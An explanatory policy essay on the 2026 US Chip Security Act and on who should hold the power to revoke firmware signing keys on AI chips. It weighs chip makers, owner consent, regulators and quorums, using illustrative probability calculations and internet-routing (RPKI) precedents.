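The chip industry opposed the bill. On 3 March, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A House committee approved a rewritten version of the bill later that month, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

By June, the measure no longer included the phrase about modifying chips. Huizenga (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Exporters could also comply through on-site audits.

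Supporters overstate this clause. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause in the June text says only that the Act does not order the Secretary to require them. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one, and another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. The clause is still strong evidence that the sponsors did not want this law to create a kill switch.

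In December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to put it in the final package. Unnamed sources told her that the bills had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

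Under the Act, companies, and in some cases the government, would learn where a chip is. Knowing a chip's location is not one of the three powers, since an official who learns that a chip has reached a prohibited buyer still needs a signed instruction to stop the chip and a way to deliver that instruction.

### Five ways to assign the power

A good arrangement must allow quick revocation of a leaked key without making it easy to revoke an uncompromised one. It must also let someone correct a mistaken revocation. None of the five arrangements below does all three well.

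| Arrangement | Response to a leaked key | Resistance to error, theft and coercion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker alone | Fastest | Weak, because one failure is enough | Good while the maker is able and willing |
| Maker signs, owner consents | Uneven, because some owners delay | Better, and damage is limited to owners who agreed | Good, with working machines to compare |
| Government | Probably slow, and needs the maker's help | Weak against its own misuse | None without the maker |
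| Quorum | Hours or days | Strong against theft, weaker against shared mistakes | Depends on who signs firmware |
| No key revocation | None | No revocation to misuse, but a stolen key works indefinitely | Not needed for revocation |

**The chip maker alone** could hold the power to revoke keys. It knows which firmware each key has signed, can test a revocation on its own hardware, and can sign a repair the same day, so no other arrangement is likely to deal with a leaked key faster. But thieves, blackmailers and government officials would have one obvious target, and one careless release could affect every customer. The maker may also hesitate to disclose an embarrassing theft. If it goes out of business, its customers can no longer get keys revoked or repairs signed.

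If the owner's consent is required, the chip burns the fuse only when the maker has signed the revocation and the owner has approved it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising the maker and an independent 5% chance of compromising a particular owner, the chance of compromising both is 0.25%. Other owners are still safe because each must approve the change separately. The opt-in fuse on NVIDIA's DRIVE computers is a simple form of this, though opting in once approves all later increases in the rollback floor.

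If an owner approves changes to chip keys by clicking a button in the server management software, anyone who breaks into that software can approve them too. Approval should instead require a key that the owner keeps elsewhere, and it should cover one batch of machines at a time. Without the batch limit, a company with 100,000 chips can still lose them all through one bad decision.

A government regulator would have less commercial reason than a chip maker to hide a leak. Petrie gives a similar reason for keeping licensing decisions away from chip makers, who might avoid refusing a customer because of the bad publicity. But a regulator doesn't write the firmware, so it would depend on the maker to say which devices are ready and to repair any that fail. It also couldn't protect foreign owners from coercion by its own government. China's questions about the H20 suggest how buyers would react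 to a chip that a US agency could openly disable.

In a **quorum**, several organisations share the power, and a revocation needs signatures from a minimum number of them. They might include the chip maker, a large cloud company, an independent laboratory and regulators from two countries. This resists theft and pressure better than a single signer does, and how much better depends on how many organisations take part and how many must sign.

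Giving no one the power to revoke keys suits a small group of machines in a guarded building, whose owner could replace or disconnect them if a key leaked. In a large fleet, a stolen key would stay useful to a thief for as long as the hardware is in use. Even without revocation, a thief who can sign firmware may still be able to disable chips by raising the rollback floor, the lowest firmware version a chip will accept, above the version of any legitimate firmware.

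### How many signatures to require

Suppose five holders share the power, and an attacker compromises each with probability 5%, independently of the others. If any one signature is enough, a wrongful revocation is possible unless all five stay safe:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

Sharing the power this way makes matters worse than having one holder, because the attacker has five chances. If the rule requires three signatures, the attacker needs three, four or five of the holders:

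10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

There are 10 ways to choose three of the five holders and 5 ways to choose four.

The holders also have to be available when a key leaks. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, a rule of three in five fails when three or more are missing, which happens 0.86% of the time. A rule that needs all five fails whenever anyone is missing:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

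| Signatures needed, out of five | Wrongful revocation possible | Quorum unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three is a sensible choice on these numbers. Going from three to four removes about a tenth of a percentage point of risk from attackers and adds more than seven points of risk that nobody can respond in time. However, an organisation that can tolerate a day's delay might reasonably choose four, because a missing holder may return the next morning but a burned fuse is permanent.

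The same figures help to judge whether revocation is worth having. Suppose a signing key has a 1% chance of leaking each year, or about 4.9% over five years, and the risk of a wrongful revocation over the same period is 0.12%. Revocation is the better choice unless a wrongful one would do more than about 40 times as much harm as a leaked key that nobody can retire. If a single holder can revoke keys and the risk of a wrongful revocation is 5%, the two risks are about equal and the case for revocation is much weaker. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the choice of who signs revocations can decide whether the mechanism makes a fleet safer.

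With licensing, the harmful act is refusing to sign. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from all of several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Requiring all five holders to sign is the safest rule for revocation but can be the most fragile for licensing, because any one of them can shut down the fleet by refusing, and an attacker who compromises one could force it to refuse. The 22.6% figure then applies to this strictest rule instead of the loosest. If only three of the five have to sign, an attacker needs to block three.

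### When five holders fail together

The calculation assumes that the holders fail separately. Suppose they all use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a flaw that exposes every holder at once. The risk under a rule of three becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%

That is almost ten times the original figure, and requiring all five signatures would lower it only to about 1%. Using different software would help far more than requiring more signatures.

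If revoking a key requires signatures from three of five holders, no country should have authority over more than two of them, so the holders must be spread over at least three countries. If three were in the US, one set of court orders could produce a valid revocation. Those three could also block every revocation by refusing to sign, and if the rule required four signatures, two holders would be enough to block it. Each holder should also be counted under its parent company's country, since a subsidiary abroad may still take orders from home.

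Key holders' mistakes are harder to keep independent than thefts of their keys. If all five holders approve a revocation because the chip maker told them that every device was ready, their approvals amount to a single check. Suppose instead that each reviews the revocation independently but has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. At least three will miss it about 16% of the time, only a modest improvement on one reviewer. If the fault is subtle enough that each has a 60% chance of missing it, a majority will miss it 68% of the time. Holders should therefore look at different evidence. One could test the revocation on old hardware while another checks how many devices have reported that both boot slots are ready.

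An existing chip might not need any changes to work with a quorum. With threshold signing, each holder has a share of one private key, and enough holders together can produce a single signature that the chip verifies like any other. However, someone with a complete copy of the key, made before it was divided, could also produce a valid signature, and the chip's check wouldn't distinguish the two. A new chip could avoid this by checking several separate signatures, but it would need more fuses and more code in its boot ROM.

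The quorum also shouldn't have to reassemble to fix a mistaken revocation. It could approve a revocation only after owners have stored rescue firmware signed with a key that will remain valid. Owners could then repair their machines without anyone being given a key that could sign malicious firmware.

### What happened when internet routing faced the same problem

The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. For a long time nothing stopped a network from announcing a block that belonged to another, and traffic sometimes went to the wrong place. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) uses certificates to counter this. Regional registries certify address blocks to internet providers, providers can certify smaller blocks to their customers, and each holder signs a statement naming the network that may announce its block. Other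 networks can then reject false announcements.

In RPKI, which secures internet routing, an authority higher in the chain can revoke the certificates below it. In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013) asked what would happen if that authority made a mistake, lost control to an attacker, or had to obey a government. They found that under some conditions it could limit access to a particular address block, and that a brief fault in the system could take addresses offline. RPKI's designers had assumed that the authorities were honest and the network was under attack, and these dangers came from reversing that assumption.

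When a signed statement disappears and no other statement covers the address block, other networks class the route as unknown and normally still use it. If a statement for a larger surrounding block remains and names a different network, the route becomes invalid and many networks drop it. A boot ROM has no "unknown" category, so if a chip has no acceptable firmware, the ROM always rejects what is installed.

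Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *From the Consent of the Routed*, proposed that an authority should get signed consent from every affected party before it revokes address space. Anyone who uses RPKI can check for that consent and raise an alarm if it is missing, so the authority can't quietly revoke a certificate and pass the change off as routine.

This is the closest precedent for requiring an AI chip's owner to agree to a revocation, though it supports the principle more than the method. An alarm is useful in RPKI because the authority can reissue a certificate and restore the addresses. After a chip's fuse has burned, the owner can only learn from an alarm why the chip is dead, so the boot ROM would have to check for the owner's consent before burning a fuse.

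### An owner who refuses

One objection to requiring the owner's consent for revocation is that a hostile owner would refuse. A smuggler won't agree to disable his own chips, and a dishonest cloud company might keep a stolen key valid to run altered firmware and read its customers' data.

If a dishonest cloud company's GPUs still accept a stolen key, others can respond without touching the fuses. If a GPU's attestation report covered its revocation fuses, as the reports from NVIDIA's switch trays do, a customer could see that the GPU still accepted the key and take their work elsewhere. NVIDIA could also put the machine's attestation certificate on hold, but neither step would help customers who never check attestation.

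Dropping the consent rule wouldn't stop smugglers either, because they can keep their chips away from the manufacturer's updates. Revocation without consent would mainly reach honest owners, who install what their supplier sends. Only a licence that needs renewal would reliably stop smuggled chips, but it would make everyone else's chips depend on renewal too. Governments may decide that this is worth the risk, as Petrie does, but they should decide it separately from how to retire a leaked key.

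A compromise would let a quorum override an owner's refusal. This would speed up the response to a serious leak, but a government or thief who gained control of the quorum could bypass every owner at once. The override is easier to justify if it permits only reversible steps, such as putting a certificate on hold, and lets only the owner decide whether to burn fuses.
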